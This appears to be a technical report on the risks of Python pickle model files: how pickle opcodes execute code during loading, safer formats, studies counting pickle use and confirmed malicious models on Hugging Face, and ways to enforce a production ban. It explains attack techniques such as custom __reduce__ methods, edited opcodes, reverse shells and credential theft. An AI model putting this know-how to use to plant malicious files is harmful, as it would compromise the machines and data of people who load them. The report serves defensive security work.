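# Blocking Python pickle model files in production, allowing them in research, and converting models to safer formats

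## Model files, pickle and the two environments

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers computed from data during training. To use the model later or on another machine, someone has to save it to a file and then load it. Python, the main programming language of machine learning, comes with a format called pickle that many people use for this. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Whoever writes the file can therefore choose code that will run on the computer that loads it.

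Some organisations respond to this danger by blocking pickle files in production, on the systems that serve models to users or business processes. They allow pickle files in research, on the machines where staff train, test and compare models. They convert a model to a safer format when it moves from research to production.

### What a model file holds

Most of a model file consists of weights, the numbers the model learned, which programs keep in arrays called tensors. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the neural-network library PyTorch, lists the ten named tensors in a small image classifier. They hold about 62,000 numbers, 48,000 of them in one layer's 120-by-400 grid, whereas a large language model has billions.

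To make predictions, a program needs both the model's weights and its architecture, which specifies the operations to perform on the input, their order, and the tensors each one uses. In PyTorch the architecture is usually defined in Python source code, so a program that loads only the weights must already have that code. Inputs such as sentences or customer records must also be preprocessed, or turned into numbers, in the same way as during training. If production scales its inputs differently, the model may return wrong answers without raising an error. Some files bundle the preprocessing with the model, and others leave it to the surrounding program.

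A model file may also contain training state. Resuming an interrupted training run requires the internal state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and usually the number of passes completed and the latest error score. A file saved with this state is called a checkpoint, and according to Inkawhich it is often two to three times the size of the model alone. A model used only to make predictions doesn't need the training state.

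A running model cannot be saved to disk as it is, because its objects refer to one another by their position in memory, and those positions are valid only while the program is running on that computer. Serialisation converts the objects and their references into a sequence of bytes that a program can store or send. Loading, or deserialisation, rebuilds the objects from the bytes.

### Pickle and the file endings that hide it

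Pickle is Python's built-in solution to that problem, and its attraction is that it works on nearly everything. The official documentation, *pickle*, by Kerr and Warsaw, compares it with JSON, a text format common on the web. By default, JSON can represent only some of Python's basic types and no programmer-defined classes. Pickle can represent a very large range of types, many of them automatically, which suits trained models. A decision forest, for example, may contain hundreds of trees, each with its own arrays and settings, and a single call to pickle saves them all. Batchelder's *Pickle's nine flaws* also notes that pickle handles arbitrary objects without a schema (an advance description of the data), but it puts insecurity at the top of its list of flaws.

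Pickle model files are common partly because PyTorch built its own save function on pickle, and partly out of habit. Inkawhich recommends saving only the weights, but concedes that saving the whole model takes the least code. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the save function still uses pickle by default, but since version 2.6 PyTorch normally loads files with a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file use only callables (Python functions or classes) on an approved list. Users can switch this restriction off.

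This convenience causes problems even without an attacker. Pickle records a class's name and location but not its code, so a file that holds a whole PyTorch model can stop loading after a developer reorganises the source folders. The security risk is a bigger problem. Kerr and Warsaw tell readers never to load pickle data from an untrusted source, "or that could have been tampered with". The second condition is harder for an organisation to meet, since a file from a trusted colleague may sit in several storage systems before anyone loads it.

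Few of these files have an ending that identifies them as pickle, as .pkl does. PyTorch users generally write .pt or .pth files, which are normally zip archives containing a pickle file called data.pkl, with the raw numbers stored beside it. By convention they give checkpoints the ending .tar, although PyTorch has written zip archives by default since version 1.6. Hugging Face runs the largest public site for models, and its guide *Pickle Scanning* lists pytorch_model.bin as another pickled file, but many kinds of software use .bin for other data. The ending .ckpt, for checkpoint, is common on PyTorch pickles and also on TensorFlow files in a different format. Files that end in .joblib come from joblib, a library for saving large arrays efficiently. scikit-learn is a popular library for classical machine learning, and its guide to saving models, *Model persistence*, classes joblib as pickle-based.

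A file's extension doesn't prove what it contains, because anyone can rename a file and one extension can cover several formats. *serialization.md*, a developer note on an older PyTorch format, describes a file called model.pt that holds readable Python source code alongside its pickle files. A check for pickle therefore has to read the file's bytes, including those of any files inside an archive.

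### Formats that store data and formats that store instructions

A pickle file is a series of instructions, called opcodes, that Python's loader follows in order. Some opcodes import a function and call it. Other formats store a description of data, which the loading program reads according to fixed rules. A pickle-free format is loaded without interpreting pickle opcodes. The table compares pickle with the four most common alternatives.

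| Format | What it stores | Does loading interpret instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, as steps for rebuilding it | Yes. Without a restricted loader, the steps can call any function the machine can import |
| Safetensors | Tensors, with a short header that describes them | No |
| GGUF | Tensors, plus labelled facts such as the architecture's name and the vocabulary | No, though the file may include a text template for an application to run later |
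| ONNX | Weights and a computation graph | No Python instructions. A separate program executes the graph to make predictions |
| skops | scikit-learn models, as object types and their contents | No pickle instructions. The loader builds objects only of types it trusts or the user approves |

Safetensors is the narrowest of these formats. Hugging Face developed it and gave it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file with a simple header, raw data and no executable content. The model's architecture has to come from somewhere else. GGUF, a format for running language models on the ggml software, carries more information but still names the architecture without describing its operations. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, mentions a computation graph only as a possible future extension.

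A computation graph describes the operations a model performs, in order, without Python code. ONNX stores the graph together with the model's weights, and the production machine needs only a program that can execute it. An ONNX file therefore contains instructions as well as data, though the instructions are mathematical operations. Scikit-learn ranks ONNX as the most secure of the methods it compares, but still advises running ONNX models in a sandbox (an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine), because a graph can express arbitrary computations and so exhaust memory or processing time. The skops developers also warn that their own format is under heavy development and may have security problems.

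*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts fifteen model formats by their exposure to code injection. It rates pickle and four other Python formats, including joblib, as vulnerable, and four TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly vulnerable because they allow custom operations or embedded functions. The other six, including safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, had no known route for code injection when the researchers wrote. A ban on pickle alone therefore still allows some risky formats. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to flexibility, because a format that can rebuild any object must be able to run the code that builds it.

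### From hub or training run to production

Staff either train a model themselves or download one from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, where Zhao and colleagues counted 752,269 models in July 2024. In the research environment, they load the model file, test it, and may train it further on the organisation's own data before saving it again. They add promising versions to a model registry, the organisation's own store of models and their versions. A person or an automated check then approves a version and moves it to production, a step called promotion.

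MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, a guide to a widely used model registry, explains that a team can attach an alias such as "champion" to one version of a model. Production code can then load the model by that alias instead of by version number. When somebody moves the alias, production picks up the new version the next time it loads the model, with no change to its own code. Anyone with permission to move the alias can therefore choose which file production loads and, if that file is a pickle, can make production run code of their choice.

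Some models are trained in production, so no model file has to be copied there from another environment. Databricks, which sells a machine learning platform, recommends this approach in most situations. Teams promote the training code, which is reviewed and tested like any other software, and then train the model in production. Databricks' *Upgrade ML workflows to target models in Unity Catalog* says that retraining can be too expensive, and describes copying the model from the test environment to production in those cases. This is nearly always the case for a large model from a hub, since the organisation that downloads it seldom has the data or the computing power to retrain it.

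Different people can tamper with the file at different points on this path. At the hub, an outside uploader can do so with only an account. Zhao and colleagues add that an attacker can exploit someone else's reputation by using a leaked access token to publish from a respected account, or by registering a name that a known organisation has abandoned. A digital signature helps against some of these attacks, but Hugging Face points out that it only shows where a file came from and does not guarantee that the file is safe.

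An attacker inside the organisation is either an employee or someone using an employee's stolen credentials. Under Databricks' recommended permissions, data scientists can read and write in the development area, so any of them, or anyone who has stolen one of their passwords, could replace a model there. They typically have no write access to production, which a smaller group of engineers controls. To reach production, an attacker who starts in research must get a malicious file promoted or steal the credentials of an engineer or of the automated system that moves models. Renaming, scanning or converting a file on arrival does not protect against someone replacing it later.

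### The rule and the reasons behind it

Hugging Face stated the rule publicly at an early stage, in a post about its work with the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz's researchers had used pickle to run their own code inside the sandboxed machines on which Hugging Face runs models, and Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses before it published the post. The post's list of good practices for users of open models includes the line "Don't use pickle files in production environments". Hugging Face also recommends safetensors and advises users to test models in virtualised environments outside production. A virtualised environment is a simulated computer that staff can cut off from other systems and delete afterwards.

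Hugging Face's advice leaves each organisation to decide who converts a model and when, and whether researchers may load pickle files on an ordinary workstation. For its own site, the company considered both a complete ban and doing nothing, and decided "for now" to accept pickle files, scan them, and label the ones that look dangerous. It explained that many uses of pickle are low-risk or only for testing, and that people find the format familiar and easy. It also said it might end support for pickle later.

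One reason to treat production and research differently is that an attacker could gain more from a production machine. It handles live requests, often holds customers' data and credentials for other systems, and may run for months with nobody watching closely. Code hidden in a model has whatever access that machine has. A research machine can have much less access if staff have isolated it, and they can wipe it after a bad test.

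The two environments also use model files differently. Scikit-learn's guide to choosing a format first distinguishes users who need the Python object back from those who need only predictions. Production usually needs only predictions, for which the guide suggests ONNX if the model can be converted. A researcher who wants to inspect a model, change it or resume its training needs the Python object, which can't be recovered from an ONNX file.

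Researchers try many models and drop most of them, so converting every file on arrival would waste effort on models that nobody keeps. Far fewer models are promoted to production, and those go through checks anyway. Databricks' production workflow, for example, already validates a model's format, and that step is an obvious place to enforce a ban on pickle.

The last reason is compatibility rather than the risk of attack. A pickled scikit-learn model needs the same package versions it was trained with, and the project does not support loading it under any other version of the library. Researchers can keep old packages for one experiment, but a production team that uses the model for years has to either put off updates, including security fixes, or retrain it.

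## How loading a pickle file runs code

Python loads a pickle file by running the file's opcodes in a small interpreter called the pickle machine. Most opcodes only create numbers, text and lists, but a few can import and call almost any function on the computer.

### The pickle machine

An opcode is one byte long, and some opcodes are followed by an argument, such as the characters of a piece of text. The machine keeps objects in two main places, the stack and the memo. Opcodes add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects used more than once. If two layers of a model share a tensor, for example, the memo lets the machine use the same tensor in both layers instead of making two copies.

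The loop that loads a pickle file is only a few lines of Python's source code. It reads a one-byte opcode, runs the routine for that opcode, and repeats. When it reaches the STOP opcode, it takes the top object off the stack and returns it to the program that requested the load. The loader ignores any bytes after STOP.

The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it runs each opcode once, in order. *Never a dill moment*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that these limits don't make the format safe, because the machine can call ordinary Python functions. Those functions can contain their own loops and conditions, and they run outside the machine, which only receives the result.

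Pickle has no official specification. Instead, the standard Python release contains three programs that each interpret the format (Applegate and Kellas, 2026, *PICKLEFUZZER*). Two of them load files: a more readable one written in Python and a faster one written in C, which Python normally uses. The third, pickletools, lists a file's opcodes without running them, and Python's documentation recommends it for examining files from untrusted sources. Running the pickle module itself as a command also displays a file's contents, but it does so by loading the file.

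### Opcodes that import, call and alter

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the opcodes that matter for security into three groups. The table gives the main ones.

| Group | Opcodes | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL | Fetches a function, class or other object by its module and name |
| Import | EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Fetches an object by its number in a registry |
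| Invocation | REDUCE | Calls a callable with arguments from the stack |
| Invocation | NEWOBJ | Creates an object of a given class |
| Invocation | BUILD | Restores an object's saved state, using the object's own method if it has one |
| Alteration | SETITEM, APPEND, ADDITEMS | Adds an entry to a dictionary, list or set |

GLOBAL reads a module name and an object name from the file, while STACK_GLOBAL takes them from the stack. Both pass them to find_class, which finds functions as well as classes. It imports the module if Python has not already done so and returns the object with that name. By default, it accepts any module that Python can find on the machine, including the standard library and every installed package. Importing a module for the first time also runs its top-level code, so Trail of Bits warns that an import can be dangerous even if the file never calls what it imported.

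The EXT opcodes save space by storing a number in the file instead of a class's full name. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the design document for version 2 of the format, describes a registry in which programs can assign numbers to classes they save often. What a number stands for depends on the registry's contents when the opcode runs, so someone who reads the file cannot always tell what an EXT opcode will import. Qin and colleagues found that existing scanners, which inspect a file before anyone loads it, do not track this reliably.

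REDUCE is the most direct of the opcodes that invoke callables. It takes a callable and its arguments from the stack, calls the callable with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack. The Python version of the loader does this in four lines, without checking what the callable is. NEWOBJ creates an object by calling the class's `__new__` method, normally without calling `__init__` afterwards.

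BUILD can also run code. If an object has a \_\_setstate\_\_ method, BUILD calls it with the saved state. Kerr and Warsaw give the example of a class that reads a text file line by line. When Python loads a saved reader, \_\_setstate\_\_ reopens the file and reads forward to the line where the reader had stopped. Even a class written without malicious intent can therefore open files and do other work before loading has finished.

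The alteration opcodes usually fill lists and dictionaries that the machine has just created. However, SETITEM does not check where its target came from, or even that it is a dictionary. If an import opcode has put one of the running program's own objects on the stack, SETITEM can change that object, and the change lasts after the load is over. Qin and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, because a file can alter a program's behavior without itself calling a suspicious-looking function.

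### A harmless pickle, step by step

Python's built-in function len returns the length of its input, so len("model") returns 5. Loading the following 28-byte pickle file makes Python run len("model"). The last column shows the stack after each step, with the top on the right.

| Step | Opcode and argument | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PROTO 4 | The machine notes the format version | empty |
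| 2 | SHORT_BINUNICODE "builtins" | A module's name goes on the stack | "builtins" |
| 3 | SHORT_BINUNICODE "len" | A function's name goes on top | "builtins", "len" |
| 4 | STACK_GLOBAL | The machine takes both names and imports the function | the function len |
| 5 | SHORT_BINUNICODE "model" | A piece of text goes on top | the function len, "model" |
| 6 | TUPLE1 | The machine wraps the text as a list of one argument | the function len, ("model",) |
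| 7 | REDUCE | The machine calls len with that argument | 5 |
| 8 | STOP | The machine returns the top object | empty |

The table leaves out a few opcodes that Python's pickle module would add, because they would not change the result. These opcodes copy objects to the memo or help the loader read ahead.

Steps 2 and 3 produce only two names as text, which step 4 turns into a working function. The machine then treats len like any other callable. With a different module and function name, the same eight opcodes in the same order could delete a file or send data to another computer. The format doesn't mark callables as safe or dangerous. Kerr and Warsaw give an example of a hand-written pickle that calls Python's function for running operating-system commands. Their command only prints a greeting, but it is stored as text in the file and could be changed.

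The names are a useful clue, and scanners and restricted loaders both rely on them. But names alone can't show whether a file is safe, because many functions are harmful only with certain arguments. Python's getattr, for instance, fetches part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues note that it can be used maliciously, yet legitimate image-recognition models from the YOLO family need it to load.

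### How a class chooses the function that rebuilds it

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for simple types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. For any other class, by default it creates an empty object of that class and restores its saved attributes. This is enough for many classes, but not all. A tensor, for example, keeps its numbers in a block of memory outside ordinary Python objects, so a function has to set up that memory again.

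A class can define a method called \_\_reduce\_\_, which tells pickle how to rebuild its objects. The method normally returns a callable and its arguments, plus up to four optional items, such as state to restore or list entries. When a program saves the object, pickle runs \_\_reduce\_\_ and writes the callable's name and the arguments to the file, followed by the REDUCE opcode.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small invented library. Its Tensor class has a \_\_reduce\_\_ method that returns a function for reading weights, together with the name of the file that holds them. On loading, the machine imports the function, calls it with the file name, and puts the finished tensor on the stack. These are the same steps as in the len example, and here they do what the library's developer intended.

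An attacker can write a class whose \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns some other function. Pickle does not check that the function is related to the class or that it returns an object of the right type. The victim does not need a copy of the attacker's class, because \_\_reduce\_\_ ran on the attacker's computer when the file was saved, and the file contains only its results. The victim's computer needs only the function named in the file, which may well come with Python.

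An attacker can also edit the opcodes of an existing model without writing a class. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) show this in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a call that lists the files in the current folder and left the network's own data in place.

A pickle file can carry an attacker's own code, even though pickle saves functions by name and never saves their code. Python has built-in functions that run text as Python code, and a pickle file can name one of these and supply the text as its argument.

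### Why checking the loaded object comes too late

The code in a pickle file runs before a program can check that the loaded object is a model of the expected type. The load function returns only when the machine reaches STOP, after it has carried out every import and call. In the len example, the call happens at step 7, and the program receives the number 5 only after step 8. A type check would reject the 5 because it is not a model, but it could not undo the call.

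A malicious file may pass the check. Trail of Bits took a pickled list and added a call that printed a greeting. Loading the file printed the greeting and then returned the original list. An attacker can add a call to a pickled model in the same way, and the loaded model will still have the right type and make normal predictions.

If the machine reaches a damaged opcode halfway through a file, Python stops with an error, but this doesn't undo what the earlier opcodes did. Pickle is also a streaming format, so the machine can start running opcodes while the rest of the file is still arriving over the network.

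Any check of a file's origin must therefore finish before loading starts. Kerr and Warsaw suggest signing pickle data with HMAC, a code computed from the data and a secret key, so that a program can detect tampering. As with any signature, a match does not prove that the file is safe.

The one convenient place to intervene during loading is find_class, which runs after the machine reads a function's name and before it can call the function. A restricted loader replaces find_class with a version that rejects unapproved names. An administrator can also install an audit hook, a monitoring function. Python passes it the module and name from each lookup before the import, so the hook can record the attempt or stop it.

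### Why a patch cannot remove the danger

Python's documentation warns, "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." *3.14.6 Security*, a page from the old Python 2.2 manual, already told programmers not to load pickled data of dubious origin, such as data from a network connection.

At that time pickle still refused to call a function or create an object unless a programmer had marked the function or class as safe for loading. Van Rossum, who created Python, wanted to remove this check. In *new features for 2.3?*, a January 2003 message to Python's developers, he wrote that "Attempting to unpickle pickles from an untrusted source is insane" (van Rossum, 2003). He added that he had not written pickle with safety in mind, and that some of its security holes might be impossible to close without redesigning it.

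Later that month, van Rossum and Peters argued for removing the check because it gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had audited the code thoroughly enough to show that it worked, and known bugs made it easy to bypass. They thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting one that nobody had properly examined. Python 2.3 replaced the check with a warning.

This argument was mostly about effort. Van Rossum and Peters showed that Python could not promise a safe version of pickle without far more work, not that a safe version was impossible. A stronger argument is that the developers designed REDUCE to call the function named in the file, whereas a patch normally corrects behavior that developers did not intend. A loader that refused all such calls would also reject harmless models, because even a PyTorch file containing only weights needs a call to rebuild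 each tensor.

Compatibility is another obstacle. According to the developers' comments in pickletools, Python keeps old files readable by never removing an opcode or changing its meaning. Python has added opcodes over the years, and the current loader still accepts all the old ones.

Restricted loaders make loading much safer, but they support only part of what pickle can do, so some harmless files fail to load.

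### Formats that contain pickle

Any library that saves objects with pickle has the same problem. joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading* calls it "a fundamental property of pickle, not a joblib-specific bug". joblib's developers intended its load function for files that a team has produced itself, not for publicly distributed models.

Qin and colleagues define a model file as pickle-based if loading it requires Python to interpret at least one series of pickle opcodes. This definition fits all these cases. The series may be the whole file or a small part of an archive. The table lists the common cases.

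| Saved with | Where the pickle is | Does ordinary loading run it? |
|---|---|---|
| pickle | The whole file | Yes |
| torch.save | data.pkl, inside a ZIP archive | Yes, normally through a restricted loader since PyTorch 2.6 |
| joblib | The whole file, with raw array data in between and sometimes compressed | Yes |
| dill | The whole file | Yes |
| cloudpickle | The whole file | Yes |
| NumPy, for object arrays | Inside an .npy file, or inside an .npz archive of such files | No, unless the user allows it |
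| NeMo | In a PyTorch checkpoint, inside a TAR archive | It depends on the settings for PyTorch's loader |

PyTorch keeps the raw numbers outside data.pkl, so the pickle refers to each block of them by a persistent ID, a pickle feature for pointing to data kept elsewhere. The machine reads data.pkl, fetches each block, and calls a function that turns it into a tensor. A file of weights can therefore be several gigabytes but contain only a few kilobytes of opcodes, which is still enough to hold an attack.

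Dill and cloudpickle can save functions that pickle cannot. Pickle saves a function by writing down its name, so it cannot save an unnamed function, for example. Dill and cloudpickle write the function's compiled code to the file instead. This is convenient for a researcher who defined a preprocessing step in a notebook and wants to keep it with the model. But a legitimate file may then contain code that exists nowhere else on the computer, which makes it harder for a reviewer to tell what the file will do.

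NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, reduced the danger without changing pickle. It saves ordinary arrays, which hold only numbers, without pickle, but uses pickle for object arrays, which can hold any Python objects. Since version 1.16.3, NumPy's load function does not load object arrays unless the user turns on the allow_pickle option. NumPy made this change in response to CVE-2019-6446, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Users who turn the option on face the same risk as before.

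A pickle can be nested several layers inside a model file. In NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, the model file is a TAR archive that includes a PyTorch checkpoint, which contains the pickle. A file's extension can also wrongly suggest that it uses pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle and found that 580 load without it.

Casey and colleagues looked at the first bytes of files to determine their type, and also examined the files inside ZIP archives. A ZIP archive normally begins with the letters PK, and a NumPy file begins with a marker that includes the word NUMPY. A pickle in version 2 or later of the format begins with the PROTO opcode, which is the byte 80 in hexadecimal. Versions 0 and 1 have no such opening byte, and Python still loads them, so a file that doesn't begin with PROTO may still be a pickle.

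## How many models still use pickle and how many are malicious

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. (A repository is the folder in which an uploader publishes a model and its accompanying files.) Qin and colleagues, who published their count in October 2026, found them in 9.3% of popular repositories. The teams counted different sets of repositories, so the difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of how pickle use changed.

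### Popular models of any age

Kellas and colleagues measured the site at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. Each time, they included only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, a rough sign that people were using the models. The first measurement covered 2,296 repositories and the last 16,661.

They identified formats by file extension and counted seven extensions as pickle, including .pkl, .joblib, .pt and .bin. The count therefore includes some files that are not pickle and misses some pickle files, such as those ending in .ckpt.

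In the last measurement, 21% of repositories offered models only as pickle. The share is approximate because the same paper also reports 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of 16,661 repositories. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

Repositories containing pickle files were downloaded over 2.1 billion times a month, up from the 500 million that Applegate and Kellas give for two years earlier. The number of repositories measured grew about sevenfold over the same period, so the rise in downloads reflects the growth of the whole site rather than a shift towards pickle.

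The 2.1 billion figure also overstates how often people load pickle files, because it counts downloads per repository and doesn't show which file anyone loaded. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, often because the uploader had kept the old pickle file after converting the model. The pickle-only repositories, whose users had no alternative, accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

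### Popular models from the past year

Qin and colleagues searched 10,023 repositories for files with any of 13 file extensions. The repositories were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. If Hugging Face's pickle scanner had returned a valid result for a file, they accepted it as pickle. They tested the other 1,266 files themselves, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container.

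The final set contained 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, an average of about ten each. Some belong to well-known organisations. The most popular repository, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month, and one from IBM had 2.6 million.

Some new repositories contain a pickle file even though users can load the model's weights without it. Kellas and colleagues observed that large developers now release language models in safetensors or GGUF. Other people then fine-tune these models (train them further for a particular use), and some upload the result with an extra pickle file that records the training settings.

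### Why the two shares are not a trend

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661 of any age | 10,023 less than about a year old |
| Period | March 2025 | Created July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Downloads a month | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| How they recognised pickle | Seven file endings | Thirteen file endings, then a check of the files |
| Share with pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

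The March 2025 figure includes models that people still download but that were uploaded years earlier, when pickle was the usual choice. *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, an analysis by the data software company Splunk, estimated that pickle and PyTorch files made up 83.5% of the models on Hugging Face in March 2023. That share is too high because Splunk's search did not include safetensors files, but pickle clearly dominated.

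A rough calculation shows how much the share of repositories with pickle depends on which repositories are counted. In March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories, or about 7,500, had pickle files. If all 16,661 stayed popular and none dropped pickle, adding the 10,023 newer repositories, 929 of them with pickle, would lower the share to about 32%. The share would fall by 13 percentage points even though no old repository had changed and the number with pickle had risen.

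Together, the studies suggest that developers of popular new models have largely stopped using pickle, while many older models still in use contain it. The studies don't show how quickly developers switched, because nobody has applied Qin and colleagues' method to repositories that were new in earlier years. Qin and colleagues' sample may favour language models from large developers, since a repository had to become popular within months of its creation to be included.

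An organisation that blocks pickle in production will therefore mostly block older public models. It will also block pickle models that its own staff have saved, which neither study could count. Both studies leave out nearly all of Hugging Face's less popular models. The site hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to Applegate and Kellas, and only a small fraction pass 1,000 downloads a month.

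### Warnings and confirmed cases

Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 files in Qin and colleagues' study, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected the opcodes of the 21 "unsafe" files, as well as the 685 pickle files with no scan result, and found nothing malicious in either group. Most of the "unsafe" files were YOLO models, which need getattr to load. The study found no malicious files among popular new models, but the team did not check the "safe" and "caution" files by hand, so it may have missed some.

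Some of the largest published numbers are counts of warnings, which are a poor measure of malice because harmless models can trigger them too. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million Hugging Face models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%).

The best recent count of confirmed cases is much lower. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran models on isolated machines and recorded their requests to the operating system. They confirmed 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, about one in 2,600. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it, such as joblib or NumPy's. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, or 10,000 on Kaggle, a data science site.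 They continued on Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more in 224,164 models, about one in 2,100.

The true number of malicious models is probably higher than the 41 confirmed. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every warning by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, of which their own tool had caught five. If their tool missed the same proportion everywhere, the total would be about 66, though eight is a small number to extrapolate from.

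Zhao and colleagues' 2024 study found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, about one in 7,700. Ali and Case's rate is about three times as high, but the difference may partly reflect their methods. Zhao and colleagues searched models already on Hugging Face for suspicious code without running it, whereas Ali and Case ran newly uploaded models, including any that Hugging Face later removed.

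### What the malicious models did

Most of the 41 models look like demonstrations. The names of 31 contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and three accounts uploaded 19 of them. Thirty-five had no downloads when Ali and Case detected them. Ali and Case still counted a demonstration as malicious if it did something harmful, such as starting a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still online.

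The table shows what the models did. Some did several of these things, so the numbers add up to more than 41.

| Behaviour | Models |
|---|---|
| Started other programs or ran scripts | 30 |
| Connected to outside servers, in some cases to give someone remote control | 14 |
| Changed or tampered with system files or settings | 4 |
| Collected sensitive information and sent it out | 1 |
| Tried to gain higher privileges on the machine | 1 |

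None of the 41 models encrypted files for ransom or mined cryptocurrency. Twenty-two acted while loading. The other 19 acted only when a program used the loaded object, so a test that only loaded the models would have missed them.

Ali and Case classed two of the 41 as real malware. One posed as a version of Qwen2, a language model. When loaded, it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. The other, which nobody had downloaded, posed as a small set of fine-tuning weights. It collected details of the machine and its environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to outside servers.

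The later scan found two more. One was disguised as a small language model called MiniLM and had 126 downloads when Ali and Case detected it, within an hour of its upload. The other searched the victim's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. That makes four pieces of real malware in about 329,000 models, or roughly one in 80,000.

In *From .pth to p0wned*, the security company Rapid7 describes a similar case, in which a Hugging Face account uploaded several .pth files with hidden commands. When a victim loaded one, it downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control. Hugging Face already showed a warning on the files.

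Some of these models were suspiciously small. Two of Rapid7's files were 495 bytes, far too small for a useful model, and the fake Qwen2 model was about 10 kilobytes, while a real one would need about 300 megabytes. File size doesn't help detect malicious code hidden in a working model.

Popularity is not reliable evidence that a model is safe. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, which the security company thinks were probably inflated. The malware was in a Python script, not a pickle file, but an attacker could inflate a pickle model's download count in the same way.

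### What a low rate means for an organisation

A randomly chosen model is almost certainly harmless, but an organisation that loads thousands of models takes that small risk thousands of times. If a proportion *p* of models is malicious and staff load *n* models at random, the chance of loading at least one malicious model is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Ali and Case's counts.

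| Models loaded | At least one malicious model (1 in 2,600) | At least one piece of real malware (1 in 80,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 85% | 6% |

These percentages are only a guide, because nobody chooses models at random. A team that uses a dozen well-known models from established developers probably faces a much lower risk, since most of the confirmed cases were obscure uploads that nobody had downloaded. The percentages apply more closely to a team that automatically downloads and tests every new upload.

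The rates could also be too low for an organisation that loads mainly pickle files, because Ali and Case's 105,000 models included safetensors and other formats, but all the malicious ones were in formats that can contain pickle. Nobody has measured how common pickle is among all new uploads. If 9.3% of them contained pickle, the same share as among the popular models, about one in 240 new models with pickle would have been malicious.

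A low rate of malicious models also means that most warnings are false alarms. Of the 10,000 models that Ali and Case checked with other scanners, at least one scanner flagged 565, and eight of those were malicious. Staff who investigate about 70 warnings for each malicious model may start approving flagged files without checking them.

Past experience is weak evidence as well. If one model in 2,600 is malicious, a researcher who loads 500 random models has a more than 80% chance of loading no malicious ones. Someone who did load one might not notice, since the model may still work normally.

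Counts from public hubs cannot measure how likely a deliberate attack on one organisation is. An attacker may send a file to a single researcher or replace one in the organisation's own registry, and a scan of Hugging Face would find neither file. The possible damage also depends less on how common malicious files are than on what the machine loading the file can access.

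## How a production ban is enforced

An organisation that bans pickle in production needs software that detects and blocks pickle files. The software can check for them at five points: in the source code that loads models, at the proxy through which staff download models, at the registry, when a model is promoted, and in the loader on the production machine. The table lists a suggested setting for each environment.

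| Enforcement point | What it inspects | In research | In production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Source code, for functions that load pickle | Warn the author | Block the release |
| Download proxy | Files arriving from a model hub | Send pickle only to isolated machines | Refuse pickle |
| Registry | A new model's files, or the address they come from | Accept pickle and label it | Refuse pickle |
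| Promotion gate | The files that staff want to move to production | No check | Refuse any format that is not on an approved list |
| Loader | The model that a program is about to load | Allow pickle on isolated machines | Refuse pickle |

### Code checks and download proxies

Static analysis tools read source code without running it and flag risky patterns. *Enhancing cloud security in AI/ML*, an AWS post by two Amazon security engineers, recommends using them to find code that loads pickle before a team deploys it. Searching only for pickle's own load function would miss much of this code, because many libraries load pickle files through functions with other names. The post gives examples from NumPy, PyTorch, joblib and pandas (a library for tables of data). It advises teams to list every Python library in a project, find out which ones their tool already covers, and write and test custom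 rules for the rest.

Some of these functions are dangerous only with certain options. NumPy's load function loads pickled data only when allow_pickle is on, so a rule can look for that option. Recent versions of PyTorch normally use a restricted loader, so a rule that flags every call to PyTorch's load function will raise many false alarms. Flagging only the calls that turn off the restriction will raise fewer.

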